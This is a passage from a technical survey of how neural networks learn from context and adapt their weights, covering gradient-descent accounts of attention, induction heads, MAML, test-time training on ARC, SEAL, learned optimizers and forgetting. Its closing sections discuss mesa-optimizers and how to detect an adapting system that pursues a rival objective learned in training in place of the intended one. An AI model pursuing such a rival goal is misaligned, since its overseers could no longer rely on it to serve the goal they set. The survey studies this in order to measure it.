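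One step gave the exact answer only because a step size of 0.4 suits these inputs. With the examples 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, which lie on the same line, the same step gives $w=4$ and a forecast of 12 for the input 3. A network could avoid overshooting by taking smaller steps over more layers. With a step size of 0.2 on the original examples, the first layer reaches $w=1$, which gives half of each answer. The second layer reduces the remaining error by half, reaching $w=1.5$, and the third does the same, reaching $w=1.75$. The forecasts for 3 are therefore 3, 4.5 and 5.25.

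### What transformers compute on regression problems

The derivation shows that attention *can* do this, but experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to it. Researchers began with networks small enough to compare with known algorithms.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of 20 numbers, using a new random function in every prompt. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The least-squares method, which finds the best-fitting function exactly, needs 20 examples to reach zero error on these noiseless problems.

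Garg and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised functions. Its training included 32 million of them, but using even the closest one to predict a new test function's values would give an error of about 0.2. When they trained on only 10,000 functions, the closest would give an error of about 0.5, yet the network did nearly as well as before. It must have been working out the function from the examples. Other transformers learned to fit small decision trees from 100 examples, which standard tree-fitting programs could not do on the same data.

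In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared a transformer's predictions with those of several textbook methods to identify the procedure it uses. They focused especially on prompts with fewer examples than unknowns, where many functions fit perfectly and different methods give different predictions. A 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares and much less well with one step of gradient descent or with averaging the nearest examples. When they added noise, the best match was the Bayes-optimal method for that amount of noise.

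Shallower networks, with two to four layers, most closely matched ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large weights. One-layer networks most closely matched a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was loose. Akyürek and colleagues also trained small extra networks to read quantities out of the transformer's activations. The products of inputs and answers became readable around layer 7 and the fitted weights around layer 12, the same order in which a regression program would compute them. The transformer doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from its activations, so this evidence is only suggestive.

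von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, got a much tighter match by simplifying the network. They trained one layer of linear attention on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples, and compared it with one gradient step of the best fixed size. The two had the same error, including on unusually large inputs, where both got worse in the same way. The researchers then averaged the trained weights with weights they had written by hand to carry out a gradient step. After a correction for scale, the averaged network worked just as well as either original. This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because two networks with different mechanisms would usually break when averaged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) adds a proof that, on regression problems like these, one layer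 of linear attention can do no better.

Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that rescales the inputs between steps, so that directions in which the inputs vary a lot don't dominate the fit. This variant approaches the least-squares answer in far fewer steps, which largely reconciles the two teams' results. The evidence suggests that a single linear layer literally performs gradient descent, while deep networks use something faster.

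All these networks trained on prompts that were regression problems. Language models only predict what comes next, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved to next-token prediction. Each training sequence was a series of observations in which a hidden rule, new for every sequence, turned one observation $s_t$ into the next. The hypothesis was that the network fits a table of numbers $\Phi$ to the transitions so far by lowering

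$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

and then forecasts $\Phi s_t$. To do so, the network first has to bring each observation together with the one before it, because they arrive as separate tokens. The first layer of the trained transformers did exactly this. Later layers came steadily closer to the right forecast. The errors of transformers with three and seven layers fell with context length almost exactly as three and seven steps of the hypothesised algorithm predicted. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform well, without fitting it to the transformers, which makes the agreement more convincing.

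These transformers used ordinary softmax attention. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time with a linear copy, the copies of layers after the first worked nearly as well as the originals, provided the observations had enough dimensions. The linear theory therefore applies to more than linear networks, at least on this kind of data.

### What the network optimizes

The two papers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. The network contains a procedure that lowers a loss, but the procedure adjusts only $\Phi$, and the loss measures only how well $\Phi$ fits observations that have already arrived. Nothing in this procedure ranks actions or outcomes, whereas an agent that searches a maze for red objects has a goal that its actions can serve. The experiments show that training can put an optimization process inside a network, but not that it produces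 goals about the world.

Even a criterion for fitting can suit one task and not another. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the 2023 network on sequences, then gave it regression problems in the form input, answer, input, answer. Because the network had learned to treat each token as the cause of the next, it fitted the correct pairs but also $n-1$ false pairs for every $n$ examples, each made of one answer and the following, unrelated input. Its error rose at first, then fell as examples accumulated, but stayed higher than necessary. Adding a single trained separator token between the examples improved the results considerably without changing the network's weights. The learned objective had matched the training objective throughout training but was slightly wrong for the new task, and nothing resembling a goal was involved.

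### A network with the solver built in

If transformers spend several layers on approximate fitting, a layer that solves the fitting problem outright might do better. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built a language model from such layers. At every token $t$, each layer computes

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\tfrac12\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}\,\|v_i-\Phi k_i\|^2+\text{a penalty on large }\Phi$$

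and applies the result to the current query. The factor $\zeta_{ti}$ can shrink the influence of older tokens. The engineers wrote the solver, while training determines the keys and values, and so which fitting problem each layer solves.

A MesaNet with a billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens of text, predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size. It did better early in a passage, until somewhere past 512 tokens, and worse later on. Given 100 examples of word-scrambling puzzles, it scored 10.1%, compared with 7.0% for the transformer. On tests of finding facts stated earlier in the text, it scored 41.8%, and the transformer scored 52.3%.

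MesaNet does worse than a transformer on recall because it compresses everything it has read into tables of fixed size, while a transformer keeps the keys and values of every token and can look each one up. The fixed size means MesaNet needs less memory on long texts, but its solver takes extra computation, up to 30 steps per layer for each token. Stopping the solver once its answer was good enough cut this to about nine steps on average with no loss of quality. The results show that fitting small models in context helps predict real text. They don't show that ordinary language models do this, and the recall scores suggest that transformers are good at something different, looking up individual tokens from earlier in the text.

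### Copying from earlier in the text

The mechanism is probably the *induction head*. An attention head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how an induction head completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, after one occurrence of "The cat sat on the mat", it raises the probability of "sat" the next time "The cat" appears.

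This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The later head looks for a position where that record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. The rule works for names and phrases that never occurred in training, because it relies on positions in the context and needs no stored knowledge of A or B.

Removing a model's induction heads shows how much it depends on them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test, using artificial token sequences that models had to learn from context. Without their induction heads, language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is direct causal evidence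 that the models relied on induction heads for these sequences, though larger models may have other mechanisms they can use instead.

In the earlier example, a network sees 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and is asked about 3. It would answer 4 if it copied the answer of the best-matching example, and 6 if it fitted a line. Copying also gets much worse as inputs gain dimensions, because close matches become rare. In the 2023 sequence experiments, the transformers behaved as if they were fitting curves. The only step they shared with an induction head was the first, joining neighbouring tokens. What a transformer computes seems to depend on its data. The evidence favours copying and matching where tokens recur, as they do in language, and regression where the data are continuous.

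### When the ability appears and when it fades

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the training time.

Whether a network learns from context also depends on its training data. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters, then tested them on new characters whose labels they could learn only from the context. The transformers learned to do this when the training data were *bursty*, meaning that a character that occurred once in a sequence tended to recur in it. Having many rare characters also helped. With few characters, or with evenly spread ones, the networks memorised the labels in their weights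 instead. Natural text is bursty too, since an unusual name that appears once in an article will probably appear again.

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues varied the number of noisy linear regression tasks used to train a transformer. With few tasks, the transformer behaved like the ideal Bayesian learner for exactly those tasks, and it failed on new ones as the two-bias learner did on a coin of bias 0.95. Past a threshold, on the order of ten thousand tasks in their main experiment, it began to behave as if any linear function were possible. An ideal learner for the training tasks would never have done this, so the transformer generalised because it fell short of the ideal, as some of Rabinowitz's networks did.

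The ability to learn from context can also disappear. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained transformers on character sequences for much longer than usual. Learning from context rose and then faded as the networks came to rely on labels stored in their weights, even though the training loss kept falling. A penalty on large weights helped preserve the ability. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that the networks still used context to some extent. They recalled labels from their weights, but chose among the labels in the prompt.

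Large language models will probably not lose the ability to learn from context this way. In the character experiments, the same characters kept the same labels throughout, so memorizing the labels eventually worked as well as learning them from context. Large language models keep encountering new documents, with facts that their weights could not already contain. Heavily trained models of 2026 still improve a great deal from records in their context, as the experiments with simulated chores showed. The evidence suggests that the fading is a risk of narrow, repetitive training, such as a long final stage on a fixed set of tasks.

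### From small transformers to large language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the gradient-descent account to pretrained GPT models. They argued that attention to the examples in a prompt acts like a temporary change to the model's weights. On real language tasks, they found that putting examples in the prompt affected the models in similar ways to training them on the same examples.

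This claim has held up less well than the results on regression. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the argument relies on linear attention, which working language models don't use, and never specifies the loss the model is supposed to be minimizing. Deutch and colleagues repeated the similarity measurements and found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones. Shen and colleagues compared prompting with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, and found that the two led to different predictions and responded differently to changes in the order of the examples.

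Large models can do regression from examples. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or slightly beat a standard Bayesian regression program on their straight-line tasks. But many procedures could produce similar forecasts, and nobody has found a gradient step in GPT-3's weights like the one in the single linear layer. On current evidence, large language models do not literally use gradient descent to learn from context.

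Another objection is that language models learn little from the examples. In 2022, Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative by chance. On many classification tasks, accuracy barely fell. The examples helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. Apparently, the models could already judge a review, and the examples only indicated that this was the task.

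Wei and colleagues ran a harder test in 2023 by reversing every label, so that good reviews were labelled "negative". A model that only recognises the task will keep giving the usual answers, as small models mostly did. Large models followed the reversed labels, even though these contradicted their training text. They could also learn labels whose meanings were unrelated to the task. Random labels test something different from reversed labels, because they contain no rule to learn and a model loses little by ignoring them. Together, the results suggest that models recognise a familiar task when they can, and that larger models can also use the examples to learn an unfamiliar mapping.

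In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter argues that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, then tests how well it works while varying the prompts, the number of examples and the difference between examples and test questions. With many examples, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered little. However, accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks, and it fell when the test questions came from a different distribution than the examples. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and that this is a limited way to learn new tasks.

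Part of the disagreement depends on which loop one means. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that a problem can be new in the inner loop but of a kind already covered in the outer loop, like each new linear function given to Garg and colleagues' network. GPT-3's word puzzles, the reversed labels and the regression experiments all support the view that models really learn from context. They also support de Wynter's view that this learning works unevenly across tasks, and that training largely determines which regularities a model can pick up. The uneven results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the exact limits have probably changed since.

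### When the task changes within the context

Most of these experiments keep the task fixed throughout, but real contexts change. A conversation may move to another subject, or a database may get new column names halfway through. The 2023 sequence model could learn two regression tasks one after the other without being trained to do so. However, examples of the first task stay in the context and can interfere with the second.

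Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analysed regression in which the true weights drift with every example:

$$w_i=\gamma w_{i-1}+e_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is at most 1 and $e_i$ is a random change. Plain linear attention weights all examples equally, regardless of age. *Gated* linear attention multiplies the influence of everything stored so far by a factor $\lambda$ each time a new example arrives. Qin and colleagues prove that the gated version has lower error on drifting tasks, both in training and on new prompts, and they find the same in experiments.

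For example, suppose the input is always 1, and the answers are 2, 2, 3 and 3 because the relation has shifted. Weighting the answers equally gives a forecast of 2.5. With $\lambda=0.5$, the four answers get relative weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the forecast is 2.8, closer to the current value of 3.

Forgetting limits how accurate the learner can become on a task that doesn't change. When the answers to such a task are noisy, an equal average of all the examples gets more accurate with every example. With $\lambda=0.5$, the forecast never becomes more reliable than an equal average of three examples, even after thousands. The best $\lambda$ is therefore close to 1 for slow drift and lower for fast drift, and a network with a fixed $\lambda$ is right for only one speed of drift.

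Qin and colleagues' proof covers one layer with one fixed $\lambda$, which is far simpler than a language model. Practical gated networks compute a new $\lambda$ for each token, so they can in principle keep evidence while a task is stable and discard it after the task changes. They can also divide the work among many heads. In MesaNet, which was trained on ordinary text, the heads that needed the most solver steps often forgot almost nothing, regardless of the input.

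## Experiments in which the weights change after training

Changes to a model's weights persist after the context ends, but ordinary gradient descent learns poorly from a handful of examples and can damage skills the model already has. Researchers have therefore trained parts of the learning process itself, including the starting weights, the data and the rule that turns errors into weight updates.

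### A starting point chosen for learning

MAML, the best-known early method, trains only the starting weights $\phi$. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for weights from which one or a few steps of gradient descent would be enough to learn a new task. The inner loop takes a step of size $\alpha$ on task $T$:

$$w_T=\phi-\alpha\nabla L_T(\phi)$$

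The outer loop then adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the loss *after* that step, measured on fresh examples from the same task:

$$\min_\phi\sum_T L_T\big(\phi-\alpha\nabla L_T(\phi)\big)$$

Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ is trained on two tasks. Task A has the loss $4.5w^2$, so its best weight is 0. Task B has the loss $0.5(w-10)^2$, so its best weight is 10. Ordinary training on both tasks together gives $w=1$, while MAML, with an inner loop of one step at $\alpha=0.1$, gives $w=9$.

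| Starting weight | Average loss before the step | Loss on A after the step | Loss on B after the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 22.5 | 0.05 | 32.8 | 16.4 |
| 9 (MAML) | 182.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Task A has a steep loss, so one step covers nine tenths of the distance to its best weight, wherever it starts. On task B one step covers only a tenth of the distance, so it helps to start close to that task's best weight, 10. MAML's starting point has about eight times the loss of the ordinary one before learning, but only about an eighth of the loss afterwards.

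Finn and colleagues tested MAML on sorting photographs into five kinds of object that it had not seen in training. With one labelled photo of each kind, MAML was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% for fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network and 20% for guessing. With five photos of each, MAML scored 63.1% and fine-tuning scored 49.8%. In a separate test on fitting sine waves, the network kept improving over further steps, although the outer loop had optimised it to do well after one.

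MAML's main extra computation is the second derivatives that the outer loop needs to work out how a change in the starting point alters the step. Leaving them out made the computation about a third faster and barely changed the one-photo score, which was 48.1% without them. In the one-weight example, this shortcut would settle on 5 instead of 9, so the real tasks were evidently less lopsided than the ones in that example.

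### Training on the puzzle at hand

Test-time training also takes gradient steps on a new task, but usually starts from a model that nobody trained specifically for adapting. Much of the evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used this procedure:

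1. The program hides one of the demonstrations and turns it into a practice question, with the remaining demonstrations as examples. It repeats this for each demonstration.
2. It makes more practice questions by flipping, rotating or recolouring all the grids of a puzzle in the same way, up to 250 questions per puzzle.
3. Gradient descent on these questions adjusts a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the model's own, which stay frozen.
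4. The adapted model answers the real question in several flipped and rotated versions. The program turns the answers back and submits the two that win a vote.
5. The program discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original model.

A model with 8 billion weights, already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, solved 18.3% of the 400 public test puzzles without this procedure and 47.1% with it. The 47.1% figure includes the voting in step 4, so the weight changes may not explain the whole difference.

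A second experiment better isolates the effect of training on the examples. On 27 language and reasoning tasks, with ten examples per task and no voting, accuracy was 50.5% with the examples in the context and 57.8% when the model also trained on them. The model had the same examples in both cases, so the gain came from training on them. The benefit varied by task, and accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

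*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes test-time training as a dominant approach among that year's language-model entries. It soon stopped being the only way to score highly. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length in its context without retraining on each puzzle, scored 82.8% on the public puzzles.

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) varied how much two small networks, VARC and TRM, trained beforehand on other puzzles and how much they trained on each test puzzle. VARC treats the puzzle grids as images, and TRM refines its answer in repeated passes. The table shows the share of 400 puzzles solved when the program made 51 versions of each. The column headings give the number of training examples presented for a typical puzzle.

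| Network | Earlier training on other puzzles | 15,300 presentations | 300,300 presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | None | 26.1% | 34.4% |
| VARC | 130 million presentations | 34.3% | 40.0% |
| TRM | None | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| TRM | 130 million presentations | 29.0% | 33.4% |

More training on the test puzzle helped in every setting that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck tried, but it took much more computing time. For VARC, the time per puzzle rose from about two minutes to almost half an hour on one A100 processor.

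VARC gets most of its score without having trained on any other puzzle. Much of its success therefore comes from a network suited to images learning in the ordinary way from many altered copies of a few examples. TRM, by contrast, depends heavily on earlier puzzles when it gets little training on the new one. So a gain from test-time training does not by itself show that earlier training made the system a better learner. Showing that requires a comparison with an untrained network that gets the same test-time training.

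### Models that write their own training material

In these experiments, people decided how to turn a puzzle into practice questions. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to make such decisions itself in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). In their system, SEAL, the model reads new material and writes a *self-edit*, which consists of training text or instructions for training. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that produced the best copies.

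In one experiment, the self-edit was a list of implications of an encyclopedia passage, and the test was a set of questions that the model had to answer without seeing the passage again. The table shows the percentage of questions that a 7-billion-weight model answered correctly after training on one passage at a time and after training on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
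|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The outer loop added 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for 200, measured by comparing the model's own notes from before and after SEAL training. The second gain is more interesting because SEAL had trained only on single passages. Part of the improvement came from more detailed notes. Asking for longer notes also helped, though SEAL training added a similar amount on top.

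SEAL also learned to choose the transformations and training settings for ARC puzzles. Its choices produced a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before outer-loop training and 100% with the best settings people had found. The test used only eight puzzles, selected because a small model could solve them with good settings. It therefore measures how well SEAL finds a workable combination, and provides little evidence about harder puzzles.

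Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model. Each training round on the passages tested 250 self-edits, which would take two to three hours if run one after another. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on, so it can't yet train on arbitrary text.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to change itself, which could include rewriting the software around the model. In the paper's experiments, as in SEAL, the model chooses only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure uses these to update the weights.

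### Networks whose parts learn at different speeds

Another approach builds the weight changes into the network, so that no separate training job has to run. Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni introduced at the start of 2025, contains a small memory network $M$ whose weights change as the model reads. For each token the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as attention does, and trains the memory to return the value when given the key:

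$$S_t=b_tS_{t-1}-c_t\nabla\|M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\|^2,\qquad M_t=(1-a_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

If the memory already returns the right value for a token, the gradient is zero and the token causes no new change, while a surprising token causes a large change. The term $b_tS_{t-1}$ carries part of the previous change forward, so a surprising token also affects how the memory stores the tokens after it. The term $a_t$ sets how much old content fades. The outer loop trains the parts of the model that compute the keys, values and step sizes.

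In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues extend this idea to a range of speeds. They describe a transformer as having two extremes, since attention responds to every token while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Their model, Hope, adds blocks that update at various speeds between these extremes. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, and slow blocks, which change little, can partly restore what the fast ones have lost. Hope also learns part of its own update rule.

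In the version of the paper presented at NeurIPS in 2025, a Hope model with 1.3 billion weights averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests. Titans also scored about 57%, and a transformer of the same size scored about 52%. These tests use short inputs, so they show that the design makes a good language model, but not whether it keeps improving over months of use. The updates add computation for every token, and a reset erases what the fast memory has learned unless the software saves the changed weights.

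### Moving experience from the context into the weights

An agent can also learn in its context first and transfer what it learned to its weights later. Gou and colleagues did this in July 2026 with the programming tasks and text adventures described earlier. They call the transfer *experience distillation*.

The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on the records, but this teaches it to repeat everything it did, including its mistakes. Suppose an agent in a text adventure walks into a dark cave without a lamp and dies. In experience distillation, a copy of the model reads the whole record, goes back to the moment before the cave and says what it would do now. It might look for the lamp. The model then trains to make that choice without having the record:

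$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{a'_t\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid h_t,\tau)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a'_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to turn $t$, $\tau$ is the full record, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the copy that can read $\tau$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The game does not have to be replayed, because the copy only gives its next move from a point already in the record.

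| Method | Programming tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Training with rewards | 17.7% | 29.9 |
| Experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| Records kept in the context | 76.4% | 45.6 |

Training with rewards also used 9.6 times as many attempts as experience distillation on the programming tasks and 57 times as many on the games. Experience distillation saves attempts by using more computation. For the result in the table, the copy had to generate 2.8 times as much text as the records contained.

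These tests used the same tasks the model had practised, so it could score well by remembering particular solutions. On 494 new programming tasks, its success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%. This gain was about a tenth of the gain on practised tasks, but it was as large for unfamiliar code repositories as for familiar ones, so the model did learn something general.

Gou and colleagues also repeated the cycle of playing and distilling for five rounds, starting from a weaker model. Its average score on six games rose from 7.1 to 47.0. Because they cleared the records after each round, the experiment shows gains building up in the weights. Every round included all six games, so the experiment does not test whether the model forgets games it stops playing.

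### Learned rules for changing weights

The most ambitious version of learning to learn replaces gradient descent's own update rule. An ordinary optimizer moves each weight by a fixed formula, such as a constant times the gradient $g_t$. A *learned optimizer* uses a neural network $U_\phi$ instead:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-U_\phi(g_t,\ldots)$$

The outer loop trains $\phi$ by having the optimizer train many other networks and measuring how well they perform. If the optimizer also works on very different networks, the outer loop has found a better way of learning rather than a tool specialised for networks like those it was trained on.

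The largest attempt, *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. For each block of weights, a recurrent network generates a tiny network, which computes the update for each weight. On 83 test tasks, VeLO trained models faster than Adam, the usual hand-designed optimizer, even after Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam's step size. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss.

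These were fairly small networks that resembled the training tasks. VeLO did worse on tasks less like those it was trained on. It fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million weights and on runs of more than 200,000 steps. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to learn to walk learned only to stand still.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five standard optimizers with their default settings. No optimizer was best on all four. VeLO had the lowest training loss on a task about molecules, but on a large image-recognition task its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for the best standard optimizer. Rezk and colleagues also objected to the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because users have to specify in advance how many steps it will run, and whether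 it reached the target loss in time sometimes depended on that number.

The same requirement makes VeLO a poor tool for a system that has to keep learning. When Metz and colleagues split the training of 620 networks into two runs, simply continuing past the planned end was the worst of the options they compared in 52% of cases. When VeLO took over a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped at once. In the outer loop VeLO had always started from random weights, so it had learned to train networks from scratch, not to improve ones that already worked.

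In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) got much broader transfer from only 4.5 hours of training on one graphics processor. They trained their optimizer on four simple image-recognition tasks with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks used in its own training, and did better than both VeLO and a tuned version of Adam. It also trained an image model for 25 times as many steps as any run in its own training, and matched Adam on three Atari games, where VeLO stagnated.

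Celo2 transfers better partly because the outer loop learns less. It learns how to shape each update, but a fixed formula sets the update's overall size, and the user still has to choose the step size. Celo2 also uses components from hand-designed optimizers. On a smaller language model, it only roughly matches Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, and it needs more memory than Adam and about 1.3 times the running time. The result is good evidence that a learned rule can work far beyond its training tasks, but people supplied much of what makes Celo2 general.

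The strongest result in learning from rewards came from a 2025 *Nature* paper by Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Hand-designed reinforcement learning rules specify what an agent should predict, usually its future reward, and how to use the prediction. Oh and colleagues instead gave their agents extra outputs with no fixed meaning. A second network took what happened during play as input and set targets for these outputs and for the agent's choice of actions. The outer loop adjusted the second network so that agents following its targets earned more reward.

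The learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games did better on those games than any hand-designed rule. It also did better than published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that were not used to discover it. How well a rule worked on unfamiliar games depended on the tasks it was trained on. A rule trained on simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari, while adding more varied games to the training set improved results on unfamiliar ones.

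The optimizers and the reinforcement learning rule stop changing when the outer loop ends. An agent that uses the discovered rule gets better at its game, but the rule does not improve, however many games the agent plays.

### Forgetting earlier skills

A fixed rule can still fail when it trains one network on a series of tasks. In the one-weight example, training fully on task A moves the weight to 0, where the loss on task B is 50. The loss for A includes no penalty for doing worse on B. A large network has more room to fit both tasks, but gradient descent isn't directed towards weights that do so unless something in the training favours them.

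In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen measured how much a small network forgets when it learns something new. They taught it to add one to each digit and then taught it to add two. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%, and after fifteen rounds it got none of them right. Large language models forget more gradually. When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages declined steadily but did not collapse.

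The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to discard the weight changes, as test-time training does after each puzzle, but then learning can't build up. Another way is to mix old data into the new training data. In 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues took language models with up to 10 billion weights and continued training them on new text mixed with a little of the old. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, the models did about as well as models retrained on all the data, using much less computation. However, the developer must have kept the old data, and may not know which skills it covers.

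A penalty can protect old skills without old data. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a cost for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

$$L(w)=L_{\text{new}}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i(w_i-w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_i$ estimates how sensitive the old task is to weight $i$. With this penalty, one network learned several Atari games in turn and kept much of its skill, but it did not perform as well as separate networks each trained on one game.

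More recent work changes the training examples. Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that models forget less when they train with rewards on their own attempts than when they copy answers from elsewhere, because their behaviour changes less. In January 2026 they trained a model on answers it had written itself, using the same model with a demonstration in its context as the teacher. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

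This remedy can also make learning harder. Gou and colleagues tried a similar method on two text adventures, and it kept only 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain from experience, compared with over 96% for their usual method. They suspect that the learner almost never made the good moves on its own, so the teacher had nothing useful to correct. Training on a model's own attempts seems to work best when the model can already perform the new skill some of the time.

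### Losing the capacity to learn

A network can also become worse at learning *new* tasks, even when it doesn't need to remember the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Although the tasks did not get harder, the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

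Part of the explanation is that some units stop learning. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, its output is always zero, and so is the gradient that would change it. Over the long series of tasks, more units stopped learning in this way, the weights grew larger, and the remaining units became more alike. The regret bounds for online learning don't rule this out, because they assume convex losses and the losses of these networks are not convex.

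Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes. It periodically gives the least useful units new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero, so the network's answers hardly change at first. With this addition to ordinary training, the network kept its ability to learn throughout the series. Shrinking all the weights slightly at every step also helped, as did adding small random changes to them. In tests on a simulated walking robot, where the ground kept changing between slippery and rough, standard reinforcement learning deteriorated, while the version that replaced units and shrank weights continued to perform well.

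These networks were far smaller than current language models and went through many more task changes than most models do, so it is uncertain how soon a large model would fail in the same way. The remedies for the two failures can also conflict. A unit used only for an old skill will look useless during a long run of new tasks, and continual backpropagation may replace it. Elastic weight consolidation would hold that unit's weights in place, which leaves less of the network free to learn something new.

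## Experiments on whether objectives hold while a system adapts

Most of the experiments above scored a system on the task its designers set. They show whether it improved at that task, but not whether it was also getting better at something else. To find that out, an experimenter needs to plot two curves as the system gains experience, one for how well it achieves the intended goal and one for how well it achieves a rival goal it may have learned in training. The hypothetical maze agent's success rates for red objects and doors were two such curves.

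The tests have to put the two goals in conflict, as the mazes with blue doors did. They should also stay the same throughout the experiment, because a harder test could be mistaken for a decline in the agent. Even then, the curve for the rival goal could rise and the curve for the intended goal fall for more than one reason.

| Explanation | Early choice when the goals conflict | Later choice | After someone corrects the system's mistaken beliefs |
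|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rival objective, pursued better | The rival goal, often without success | The rival goal, with more success | Still the rival goal |
| A changed objective | The intended goal | The rival goal | Still the rival goal |
| Plain error | The intended goal | The wrong thing, by mistake | The intended goal again |

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* similarly proposes, in more general terms, tracking both what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities) as it accumulates experience. Most studies do only part of this. Some test an agent that can no longer learn, so they measure each only once. Others let the system adapt but track a single score, usually for safety. In others, the experimenters write the rival goal into the prompt, so the system didn't learn it in training.

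### Skill without the intended goal

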